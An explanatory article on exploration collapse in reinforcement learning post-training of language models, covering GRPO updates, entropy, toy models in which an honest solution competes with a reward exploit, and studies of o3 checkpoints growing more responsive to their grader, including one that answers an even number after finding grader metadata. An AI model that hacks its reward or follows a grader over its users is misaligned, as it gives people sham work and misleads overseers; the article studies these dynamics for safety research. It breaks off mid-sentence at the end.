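# Exploration collapse in reinforcement learning post-training and the behaviors a language model keeps

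## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on its own attempts. Each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers use RL as a late stage in building large language models, mainly to improve them at mathematics, programming and work with tools. Because the model learns only from what it tries, RL depends on exploration, the sampling of varied behaviors during training. Exploration collapse is the loss of that variety. The model settles into a few ways of responding and stops trying others, which then cannot earn reward. Some of the lost behaviors may have been better than the ones that stayed, or safer, as when a trick for passing the tests replaces an honest solution to a programming task.

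### The model and its rewards

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about small-budget RL runs, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

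Post-training is everything developers do to the network after pretraining. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written demonstrations, and then move to RL. "Base model" here means the model before the RL run under discussion, even if it has already been fine-tuned.

In RL terms, the model is a policy, a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given prompt. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat each token as an action chosen based on the prompt and the preceding tokens. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt. An outcome-based reward is given once, at the end of the rollout, and doesn't identify which tokens were responsible for the outcome.

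When answers are checkable, a program can score them by comparing a number with the known result or running tests on code. For matters of preference, developers train a second network, called a reward model, on comparisons or labels from people or another AI, then use it to score new answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both methods for the reasoning model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Rules checked the mathematics and code, one reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers scored helpfulness, and another trained on 106,000 labelled examples scored safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task.

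A program that checks outputs cannot be flattered, as Verma puts it, but it may check the wrong thing. In one of the book's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### One update, worked through

Much of the work on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 0.7 is good on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so any such algorithm needs a baseline. The older method trains a second large network to predict it. GRPO samples the same prompt several times and uses the average reward of that group. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

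$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four rollouts on one math problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens that did not affect the answer.

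Clipping and a KL penalty restrain each update. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set proportion, often about 20%, from its value when the model produced the rollout. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, which can change during training. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its first RL-only version. A penalty with a changing reference slows the policy's drift from the base model but doesn't limit how far it eventually drifts.

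If all four rollouts earn 1, or all four earn 0, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the group gives no reward signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 math problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 rollouts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

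Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the step for rewards of 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, then, leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the update is the contrast between correct and incorrect rollouts multiplied by

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For a group of four, this factor is 0.5 with two successes, about 0.43 with one or three, and zero with none or four. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the attempts in a group of $G$ all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. They applied this formula to 215,608 math problems for which another team had recorded Llama-3.1-8B's success rate. With groups of 8, 44% of prompts would yield no signal, and with groups of 16, 32% would yield none. About 11% would yield none at any group size, since the model had solved them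 in all 64 recorded attempts or in none.

Such groups are normal in training and do not necessarily make a run fail. Verma describes one run that earned zero reward for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model, and another in which a 32-billion-parameter model earned zero reward on 70% of steps but learned steadily from the rest.

### Entropy, variety and frequency

The usual gauge of exploration is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For next-token probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

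$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. Three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, for a total of about 1.03 nats. That is close to the maximum for three options, ln 3 or 1.10. With probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the total is about 0.11. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of choices: 2.8 in the first case, 1.1 in the second. Training can push a policy from one condition to the other quickly; Verma had a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

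Token entropy is easy to log, which may be why people rely on it so heavily. But it measures uncertainty only one token at a time, and two other things that matter here can change when it doesn't.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) measures variety among whole answers by applying the entropy formula to final answers, with $p_i$ as the share of rollouts that end in answer $i$. For a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, answer entropy was 1.641 on one set of competition problems and 4.878 on a harder set, even though the model chose its tokens with slightly more certainty on the harder set (token entropy 0.065 against 0.087). *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL and found the opposite pattern in some of them, where token entropy rose on average while final answers became more concentrated.

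Small reductions in the entropy of each choice also compound over a trajectory. An agent that makes 20 independent choices in a row, each with an entropy of 0.30 nats, has in effect $e^6$, or about 400, different trajectories. If the entropy of each choice falls by a sixth, to 0.25 nats, the effective number of trajectories falls by more than 60%, to about 150. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over long sequences of actions, warns of this effect.

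The other quantity is how often a specific behavior occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines it as the average trait score across the model's outputs. For a yes-or-no trait, this is the share of outputs that show it. Neither kind of entropy tracks this share, so it has to be measured directly. For example, a model that solves a task honestly in 90% of rollouts and cheats in 10% has the same entropy over the two methods as a model with the proportions reversed.

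### What rarity costs

A behavior with probability $s$ per rollout appears at least once in $n$ independent rollouts with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If a behavior has a chance $s = 1\%$ of appearing in each sampled answer, about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain it at least once. At $s = 0.01\%$, about 0.16% do. The same calculation applies to evaluation, which is why researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

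Training strongly reinforces a rare success once it appears. One correct rollout among fifteen failures has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. How long a rare behavior takes to appear depends on how widely it applies. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step. A general habit with a probability of 0.01% on every question would appear about once every 20 steps, or hundreds of times over the run's 10,400 steps. A method that solves only one particular problem would have far fewer chances to appear. The run passed through its questions only about 1.6 times, giving each question about 26 rollouts, so a method with a probability of 0.01% would have about a 0.25% chance of ever appearing.

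These figures assume a fixed probability, but training changes it because the updated policy produces the next batch of rollouts. If reward has concentrated the policy on one approach, the next groups contain more of that approach and fewer alternatives, so the next update has less to compare and mostly reinforces what is already common. This feedback loop can occur even when the reward has no flaws. Up to a point, it is how RL is supposed to work, since a policy that has found the right method should use it. *Long-MDR* therefore counts falling entropy as collapse only when it persists and the reward has stopped improving.

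### Three strengths of lock-in

Lock-in means that a behavior persists, or that alternatives to it are excluded, because of what training rewarded early on. The term covers claims of very different strength, which need different evidence.

- A behavior is *suppressed* when the model no longer samples it. Counting outputs can show this, within limits. If a behavior is absent from 1,000 samples, its true probability may still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate a run with 512 rollouts per step would go on meeting it once or twice every step.
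- It is *unreachable* when further RL, with a stated reward and a stated budget of rollouts, does not restore it. The budget belongs to the claim. A run that is ten times longer, or that starts from easier problems, may get there.
- It is *erased* when no prompt brings it back and no cheap retraining does either. To show this, someone has to try both and fail.

Wu and colleagues point out that softmax, the function language models use to compute token probabilities, gives every token some positive probability unless the developer masks it out. Erasing a behavior therefore cannot mean reducing its probability to exactly zero, but the effort needed to recover it can grow without limit.

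A behavior that RL cannot reach can still be easy to train another way, as an early failure in Verma's book shows. A search agent wrote malformed queries, and every rollout failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat and gave RL nothing to learn from. A short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples fixed the problem, and RL then made rapid progress with the same reward function. This was not lock-in, because the agent never had the skill to begin with.

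### When a safer behavior is exposed

The update treats safe behavior like any other behavior. The model keeps a safer way of doing a task if the reward favors it, but may lose it in two situations.

A model can lose a behavior when the reward does not distinguish it from an alternative. If a careful and a careless rollout both pass the check, they receive the same advantage, which is zero if every rollout in the group passes. If some fail, the more common behavior receives more of the reinforcement because more rollouts show it, and nothing counteracts the decline of the rarer one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a mild example. Its reward covered correct answers and format, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. DeepSeek attributed this to the base model's multilingual training. For its next model, it added a reward for keeping to one language,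 and performance dropped slightly, so the original reward may have slightly favored mixing languages.

In the second situation, the rival behavior earns more reward, which can happen even when every answer is graded correctly. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent, the effect stayed near zero. With four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward by following suggestions that are right half the time. The model was tiny and the answers were single letters, so it remains unclear how strongly the same training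 would push a capable model to follow suggestions.

Their account of the change is general, however. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability and $s$ the output's score for some trait. For a trait that can be read off the output itself, the change in its average level is

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If 10% of outputs show a trait and an update makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait's level rises to 15%. The equation accounts for the change but can't predict it, because $\omega$ is known only after the update. Exploration matters because the covariance is zero if no output shows the trait, however much reward the trait would have earned.

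The competition that matters most for safety, between doing a task faithfully and hacking its reward, has the same form. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* compares a faithful method that succeeds on 80% of tasks with a hack that always gets the reward. The hack earns more reward on average, so the faithful method's only advantage is how often the model tries it at the start of training.

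## A three-action model in which an early lead grows

The comparison between a faithful method and a hack comes from a model small enough to solve by hand. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL shapes what RL does to it, published it in July 2026. A policy picks one of three actions, receives that action's reward and updates. The setup has no prompts, tokens or neural network, so it represents a language model poorly but makes it easy to see what the update rule does by itself.

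### The update rule

The policy has one adjustable number per action, called a logit and written $\theta_i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The average reward is $J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$, and training moves each logit in the direction that increases it. Raising $\theta_i$ makes action $i$ more likely and every other action less likely:

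$$\frac{\partial \pi_j}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_j(\delta_{ij} - \pi_i)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $r_j$ and adding up over $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i (r_i - J)$$

So a logit changes by the action's probability times its advantage, which here is not divided by the standard deviation as it is in GRPO. The probability is in the formula because training can reinforce an action only when the policy samples it. Soubki and colleagues also saw this in simulated GRPO training.

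### Why the likelier of two equals pulls ahead

Let actions 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1, and let action 3, failure, earn 0. The average reward is then $1 - \pi_3$, and both successful actions have the same advantage, $\pi_3$. If each step is very small, the gap between their logits changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1 - \theta_2) = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,\pi_3$$

The gap $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ is the logarithm of $\pi_1/\pi_2$, so this ratio rises whenever the right-hand side is positive. Because the failure rate $\pi_3$ is always above zero, the right-hand side is positive whenever action 1 is more likely than action 2. If action 1 starts out more likely, the rising ratio keeps it more likely, and its lead never shrinks.

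Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved this for any number of actions and any rewards that are not all equal, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Their Proposition 2.1 states that the probability of every action that earns less than the maximum reward goes to zero, and that when two actions both earn the maximum, the ratio of the higher probability to the lower strictly increases. The first result follows from earlier work on softmax policies, and the second was new as far as they knew.

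Their proof uses a change of variable that also makes the model easy to calculate with. Write $v_i = e^{-\theta_i}$ and let $Z$ be the sum in the softmax's denominator. Since $v_i \pi_i = 1/Z$,

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -v_i\,\pi_i(r_i - J) = -\frac{r_i - J}{Z}$$

The right-hand side depends on the action only through its reward. If two actions have equal rewards, their $v$'s therefore fall at the same rate, so $e^{-\theta_1} - e^{-\theta_2}$ stays constant throughout training.

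Suppose the policy starts at 6%, 4% and 90%. The first updates to the logits are proportional to $0.06 \times 0.9 = 0.054$, $0.04 \times 0.9 = 0.036$ and $0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.09$. These sum to zero, as they do at every later step, so the sum of the three logits is a second constant. If the starting logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, the first constant is $1/0.06 - 1/0.04$, or about −8.33. The two constants together determine the whole path:

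| Failures | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ratio | Actions 1 and 2 under the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5 | 6.0% and 4.0% |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.2 | 30.0% and 20.0% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 4.4 | 54.0% and 36.0% |
| 1% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 12 | 59.4% and 39.6% |
| 0.1% | 97.2% | 2.7% | 36 | 59.9% and 40.0% |

Action 2's share quadruples before it starts to fall. Someone who checked this run halfway would see both methods gaining share and might conclude that training was preserving both.

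Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the runner-up's share eventually vanishes or levels off above zero. In this model it vanishes, which follows from the fixed sum of the logits. Because $e^{-\theta_2}$ always exceeds $e^{-\theta_1}$ by 8.33, $e^{\theta_2}$ can never pass 0.12, three times its starting value. If $\theta_1$ also stayed bounded, the fixed sum would keep $\theta_3$ from falling forever, and the failure rate could not go to zero, as the proposition says it must. So $\theta_1$ grows without limit, and the probability of action 1 approaches 1. Late in training, though, the runner-up's share falls only as the square root of the failure rate, so when the policy fails once in a million attempts, action 2 still has a probability of about 0.09%. A run with 512 rollouts per step would sample it roughly every other step.

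In the terms used for lock-in, action 2 is becoming suppressed but is far from erased. Let one unit of training time be one step at learning rate 1. If the developer switches to rewarding only action 2 once failures fall to 0.1%, action 2 passes 50% after about 22 units, although the lead it overturns took around 500 units to build. Action 2 stays behind in this model because nothing in the original reward favors it.

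### The lead depends on the update rule

The last column of the table shows a different algorithm, the natural policy gradient, with the same rewards. It corrects for the fact that a given change in a logit affects the policy less when the action is rare than when it is common. Barzdukas and colleagues show that this correction cancels the factor $\pi_i$, so each logit rises at a rate equal to its reward, $d\theta_i/dt = r_i$. Actions 1 and 2 have equal rewards, so their logits grow at the same rate and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 1.5. The probabilities follow the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to model populations whose members reproduce in proportion to their fitness.

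The lead therefore grows because softmax is combined with ordinary gradient ascent, not simply because success is rewarded. It is hard to tell from the mathematics how much of this effect remains in a real training run, partly because developers train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each parameter and so follow neither update rule exactly. A KL penalty also changes which policy is optimal, since the best policy under a fixed reference model keeps equally rewarded outputs in the same proportions as the reference.

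With small steps and a single update per batch, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it follows. Within a group, the division multiplies the updates of both successful actions by the same number, and on average the group's successes split between the two actions in proportion to their probabilities.

### What sampling adds

A training run never sees the exact gradient. It draws a group of rollouts and estimates. For a group of size $G$ in which action $i$ appears $n_i$ times, and with $\bar r$ as the group's average reward, Geodesic's simulations move each logit in proportion to

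$$\frac{n_i}{G}(r_i - \bar r)$$

The update now uses each action's share of the sampled group instead of its true probability, so chance affects which action gains. With groups of eight and the same starting probabilities of 6%, 4% and 90%, every attempt in the first group fails 43% of the time, and nothing changes. Action 1 appears without action 2 in 29% of first groups, and action 2 appears without action 1 in 18%. If action 2 succeeds once and the other seven attempts fail, its logit rises by $\frac{1}{8} \times \frac{7}{8}$, or 0.109, times the learning rate. Action 1's initial lead is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.405. At a learning rate of 4, that one success puts action 2 ahead, and from then on the feedback favors action 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, overtaking action 1 would take nearly forty such successes, with no updates favoring action 1 in between.

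Geodesic ran twenty simulated paths in each of two settings, all from a point where the two good actions were equally likely. With the exact gradient, the two actions stay equally likely. With sampling, the runs spread out toward one action or the other, but less so with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The starting point therefore determines a distribution over outcomes, and a single training run is one draw from it. Geodesic suggests that developers might discard and resample unlucky early steps, but has not tried this on a language model.

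Language models can also diverge like this, though in the clearest example the model set its own reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times, starting from the same weights and using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria provided. The untrained model always correctly identified itself as Qwen3.5. After training, some models identified themselves as Llama-3 or the "Guardian Angel of China," and one learned to announce that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project. The grader also changed as the model changed, which adds a second feedback loop that an ordinary test suite would not have. The experiment shows that small differences in sampling can lead identical models to very different behavior when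 the reward constrains them so little, but it doesn't show how far runs would diverge under a fixed reward.

### An honest solution worth 0.8 and an exploit worth 1.0

An early lead grows easily when rewards are equal, because no difference in reward works against it. In Geodesic's other version, the faithful method earns an average reward of 0.8, the hack, which exploits the grader, earns 1.0, and the third action earns 0.

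Suppose the policy begins with 9% honest attempts, 1% exploits and 90% failures. The average reward is 0.082. The honest logit rises at $0.09 \times (0.8 - 0.082) = 0.065$ and the exploit logit at $0.01 \times (1 - 0.082) = 0.009$. The honest logit rises about seven times as fast because honest attempts are nine times as common, which outweighs the exploit's higher reward. Under the exact gradient, the policy reaches 90% honest attempts after roughly 20 units of training time and later passes 99%, while the exploit shrinks to around 0.3%.

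Then it turns. Once failures have nearly vanished, honest attempts are what the policy mostly does, and so the average reward sits close to 0.8. An honest attempt now has an advantage of about zero. The exploit still has an advantage of about 0.2. With failures gone and the exploit at probability $x$, its share grows at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.4\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

The square on $x$ makes the start of the takeover extremely slow. The exploit needs about 270 units of training time to reach half of all attempts if it starts at 1%, and about 2,500 if it starts at 0.1%. In the run that began at 9% and 1%, the exploit does not reach half until well past 1,000 units, more than fifty times as long as the honest solution took to reach 90%. A good start for the honest solution delays the takeover by a time roughly inversely proportional to the share of attempts it leaves to the exploit. The exploit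 still wins eventually, because by Proposition 2.1 the probability of every action with less than the highest reward goes to zero. Geodesic invites readers to extend a run that seems to have settled on the honest solution and watch it turn sharply toward the exploit.

The natural gradient would greatly shorten the wait. It multiplies the odds of the exploit over honesty at a constant rate, so the exploit takes about 23 units to reach half from 1%, and about 35 from 0.1%. This rule preserves variety among equally rewarded actions, but it also makes the exploit common soonest, at least when the gradient is exact.

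Sampling weakens the protection. If the exploit has a 1% chance per attempt, about 8% of groups of eight contain it, and with large steps an early appearance can be enough to make the run end at the exploit. Geodesic found starting points from which runs using the exact gradient stay at the honest solution throughout, while some sampled runs end at the exploit. Sampling can also delay the exploit's growth, because the exploit gains only in groups where it appears. In this model, a group made up entirely of honest attempts changes nothing, even if two of the eight fail, because all eight share a single logit and their advantages cancel.

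The figure of 0.8 is an average over tasks, which is an important simplification. If a policy could tell which tasks it was able to solve, honesty and the exploit would compete separately on the solvable tasks and on the rest. On the solvable tasks both earn 1.0, and an early lead for honesty would grow, as in the first model. On the other tasks only the exploit earns a reward. Real policies can condition on the task to some degree, so a run might end with honest work on tasks within the policy's ability and hacking on the rest. The three-action model can't represent that outcome, and Geodesic lists training on several tasks among the extensions it would like to see.

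### Whether "permanent" is the right word

This model is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a learner chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and its choices have no consequences beyond the reward. Whether a learner that updates from its own samples can commit to the wrong action permanently depends on how fast it commits, and bandit theory has precise results on this.

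Suppose the better action has a 1% chance of being sampled, and that chance halves each time the learner samples the worse one. The chance that the better action is ever sampled is then at most $0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + \dots$, which is 2%, however long the learner trains. The sampled version of the natural gradient can behave like this. It divides by the probability of the sampled action to correct for rarity, and when one action dominates, each further sample of it can shrink the probabilities of the others by a constant factor. *Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung et al., 2021) showed that the choice of baseline can determine whether such an algorithm converges on the best action or gets stuck on a worse one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei et al., 2021) proved that, without outside information about which action is best, any learner that converges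 faster than a certain rate must have some chance of settling on the wrong action.

Mei and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that plain softmax gradient ascent converges to the best action with probability 1, even with a constant learning rate, if the rate is small enough. Its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so no action's probability falls faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the learner samples every action infinitely often and eventually corrects its mistakes.

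For the honest-versus-exploit case, this means that honesty's lead is temporary, with or without sampling noise. A bad behavior's lead is also temporary if the better behavior earns more reward. But the theorem is about infinite time, so a behavior could still be unreachable in any run that anyone could pay for. For example, if an action's chance of being sampled fell as $0.01/t$, its expected number of appearances in the first million steps would be about 0.14, and the learner would need some $10^{43}$ steps to expect one.

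The theorem also doesn't cover ties, because it guarantees only that an action with a higher reward eventually wins. The best-supported claim is that an early lead can last as long as the competing actions receive equal reward, and for some finite time if their rewards differ. Calling the lead permanent would require a further argument about the particular algorithm and training budget.

### Motives that the reward cannot see

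The same mathematics applies when reasons for acting compete. A coding model might solve a task because of something that functions like an intention to help the user, or like an intention to score well. The tests check only the code. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for high-level features inside the network that shape its output, without claiming that the model feels anything. It argues that exploration determines which of these motivations the reward ever evaluates.

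Barzdukas and colleagues state their proposition for exactly this kind of case. Let the policy be a mixture of fixed component policies, each with a weight:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. If $r_i$ is the average reward of component $i$ on the training tasks, the policy's average reward is $\sum_i w_i r_i$. This is the three-action formula again, with components in the place of actions, so the proof carries over without change. The theorem guarantees nothing about how the winning component behaves on other tasks. They also trained small language models to act as such mixtures, and RL then selected one component over the others.

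Geodesic calls the three components ineffective, aligned and misaligned cognition. Ineffective cognition usually fails. Aligned and misaligned cognition succeed equally often in training, but misaligned cognition usually fails the task outside it. The runs differed in how much of the initial success came from aligned versus misaligned cognition. They behaved indistinguishably during training, but only the run in which aligned cognition started out ahead behaved well outside it. With the earlier numbers, a model that starts with 6% aligned and 4% misaligned cognition has exactly the same reward curve as one that starts with 4% aligned and 6% misaligned. When failures have fallen to 1%, however, the first is 91% aligned and the second is 91% misaligned.

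The proof applies to mixtures with fixed components. Whether a language model is such a mixture is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt it. Training changes the components as well as their weights, and several motives may be active at once behind a single action. Geodesic notes that having several active motives could improve safety. A scheming motive that occasionally defects during training explains the rewarded behavior slightly worse than an honest motive does, so it could weaken relative to the honest motive even if it began with a large lead. Similarly, in the toy model, any difference in reward overcomes any lead if training lasts long enough.

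Rewarding action 1 in the toy model doesn't change the logit of action 2, but a language model's trajectories share parameters, so rewarding one can affect the others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes how one trajectory comes to dominate others within the same strategy. It derives an update for language models that still includes a trajectory's current probability as a factor, but multiplies it by a sum over all other trajectories, with a term for how strongly each pair is coupled. If two solutions share most of their steps, rewarding one may raise the other almost as much, and the lead may hardly grow. If they diverge at the first token, the three-action model is a closer fit.

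Coupling across tasks also matters. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, examines when RL selects for reasoning about the reward rather than behavior that earns reward without it. A habit that transfers between training environments is reinforced in all of them, while a trick specific to one environment has to be learned there. In this model, more diverse training can make up for a very low starting probability. The diversity needed rises as the starting probability falls, in a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. An early lead would then matter less against a behavior that is rare at first but useful in every environment. The model assumes that reward-seeking reasoning helps and transfers well, so it can't be evidence for either assumption.

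### What checkpoints of large models show

There is now some measurement of this in a frontier model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied checkpoints, saved copies of the weights, from a single RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. To find out whether a checkpoint tracked its grader's wishes or someone else's, they fine-tuned two copies of it on synthetic articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the style:

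$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, authority against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, authority for})$$

A model scores zero if it ignores both parties or gives them equal weight. The gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints. It stayed near zero in comparisons between two authorities other than the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. In honesty tests, where finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor or falsifying a report, the late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. When asked for a random odd number, one late checkpoint found stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

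The method passed a reasonable check. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the model's gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap changed far less in a second model, which Redwood judged to have internalized hacking less strongly.

These results fit the idea that RL can amplify a motive that the reward does not directly measure, but they do not show that an early lead was the cause. Sensitivity to the grader may have spread because it was already common among successful rollouts, or because it earned more reward than the alternatives. In the three-action model, these mechanisms lead to different outcomes. Telling them apart would require several runs that start with different amounts of the trait. Geodesic proposes a similar experiment with a harmless trait, such as a habit of calling software bugs goblins, which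 would earn no reward and whose starting frequency the experimenters could choose.

The trend also doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, and did not replicate the effect. With one positive case and one negative, it's not clear which feature of the o3 run explains the difference.

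Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make such questions measurable. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several RL pipelines. The rich-get-richer argument needs this kind of measurement. The growth of a lead has been proved for softmax policies under exact gradient ascent, but applying that result to language models is still an analogy. Going beyond analogy would require measuring how much of a trait's rise came from its being common at the start and how much from its being rewarded more.

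## Falling entropy in reasoning training

Falling entropy is a sign of narrowing that researchers can track in any run without deciding in advance which behaviors to count. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy while training 11 open base models. It fell steeply at the start as accuracy rose, and then both leveled off. They concluded that RL improves accuracy by using up entropy, and that accuracy stalls once none is left.

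The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. They trained on math and coding problems that a program could check, with easier problems for the weaker families. In each round the policy generated eight responses to each of 512 prompts, and the team discarded prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. The default setup had no KL penalty.

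On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. The remaining 1,600 steps brought about 7% of the accuracy gain, so accuracy rose roughly ninety times more slowly per step than in the first 200.

### A curve relating accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues fitted one formula to these runs, with $R$ as validation accuracy and $H$ as average token entropy:

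$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

In this formula, accuracy is a linear function of $e^H$, the effective number of choices per token. Each time that number falls by 0.1, accuracy rises by $0.1a$. At zero entropy $e^H$ equals 1, so accuracy can rise no higher than $b - a$.

The paper gives its fitted coefficients as plots, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose accuracy is 20% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 32% at 0.3 nats. The effective numbers of choices are 1.822 and 1.350, which gives

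$$a = \frac{0.32 - 0.20}{1.822 - 1.350} \approx 0.254, \qquad b = 0.20 + 0.254 \times 1.822 \approx 0.663$$

The ceiling is then 0.663 − 0.254, or about 41%. Accuracy is already 39.6% when entropy has dropped to 0.05 nats, so further training along the same curve can add little more than one percentage point. The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula, since a straight line in $H$ through the same two points would put it at 44%.

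For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in coding. Because the formula computes accuracy from entropy, forecasting accuracy at a later step also requires knowing the entropy at that step or assuming it will be close to zero. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with model size and differed between training datasets. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all produced the same curve, so the team treated $a$ and $b$ as properties of the model and its data.

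### Why entropy falls

Suppose an update adds a small amount $\delta_i$ to the logit of action $i$. The probability of that action changes by

$$d\pi_i = \pi_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta), \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_j \pi_j \delta_j$$

so an action gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The change in entropy is $-\sum_i d\pi_i \ln \pi_i - \sum_i d\pi_i$. The second sum is zero, because the probabilities still add up to 1. Substituting the first equation gives

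$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i \pi_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)\ln\pi_i = -\text{Cov}(\ln \pi_i,\ \delta_i)$$

In words, entropy falls when the logits that rise are mostly those of actions that were already likely. Under the ordinary policy gradient, a logit moves by the learning rate $\eta$ times the action's probability times its advantage, as in the three-action model, and therefore

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\ln \pi_i,\ \pi_i A_i)$$

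If likely actions tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy drops. If a rare action has a high advantage, or a common one has a low advantage, entropy tends to rise. Both happen in the three-action run that starts with 6%, 4% and 90% failures:

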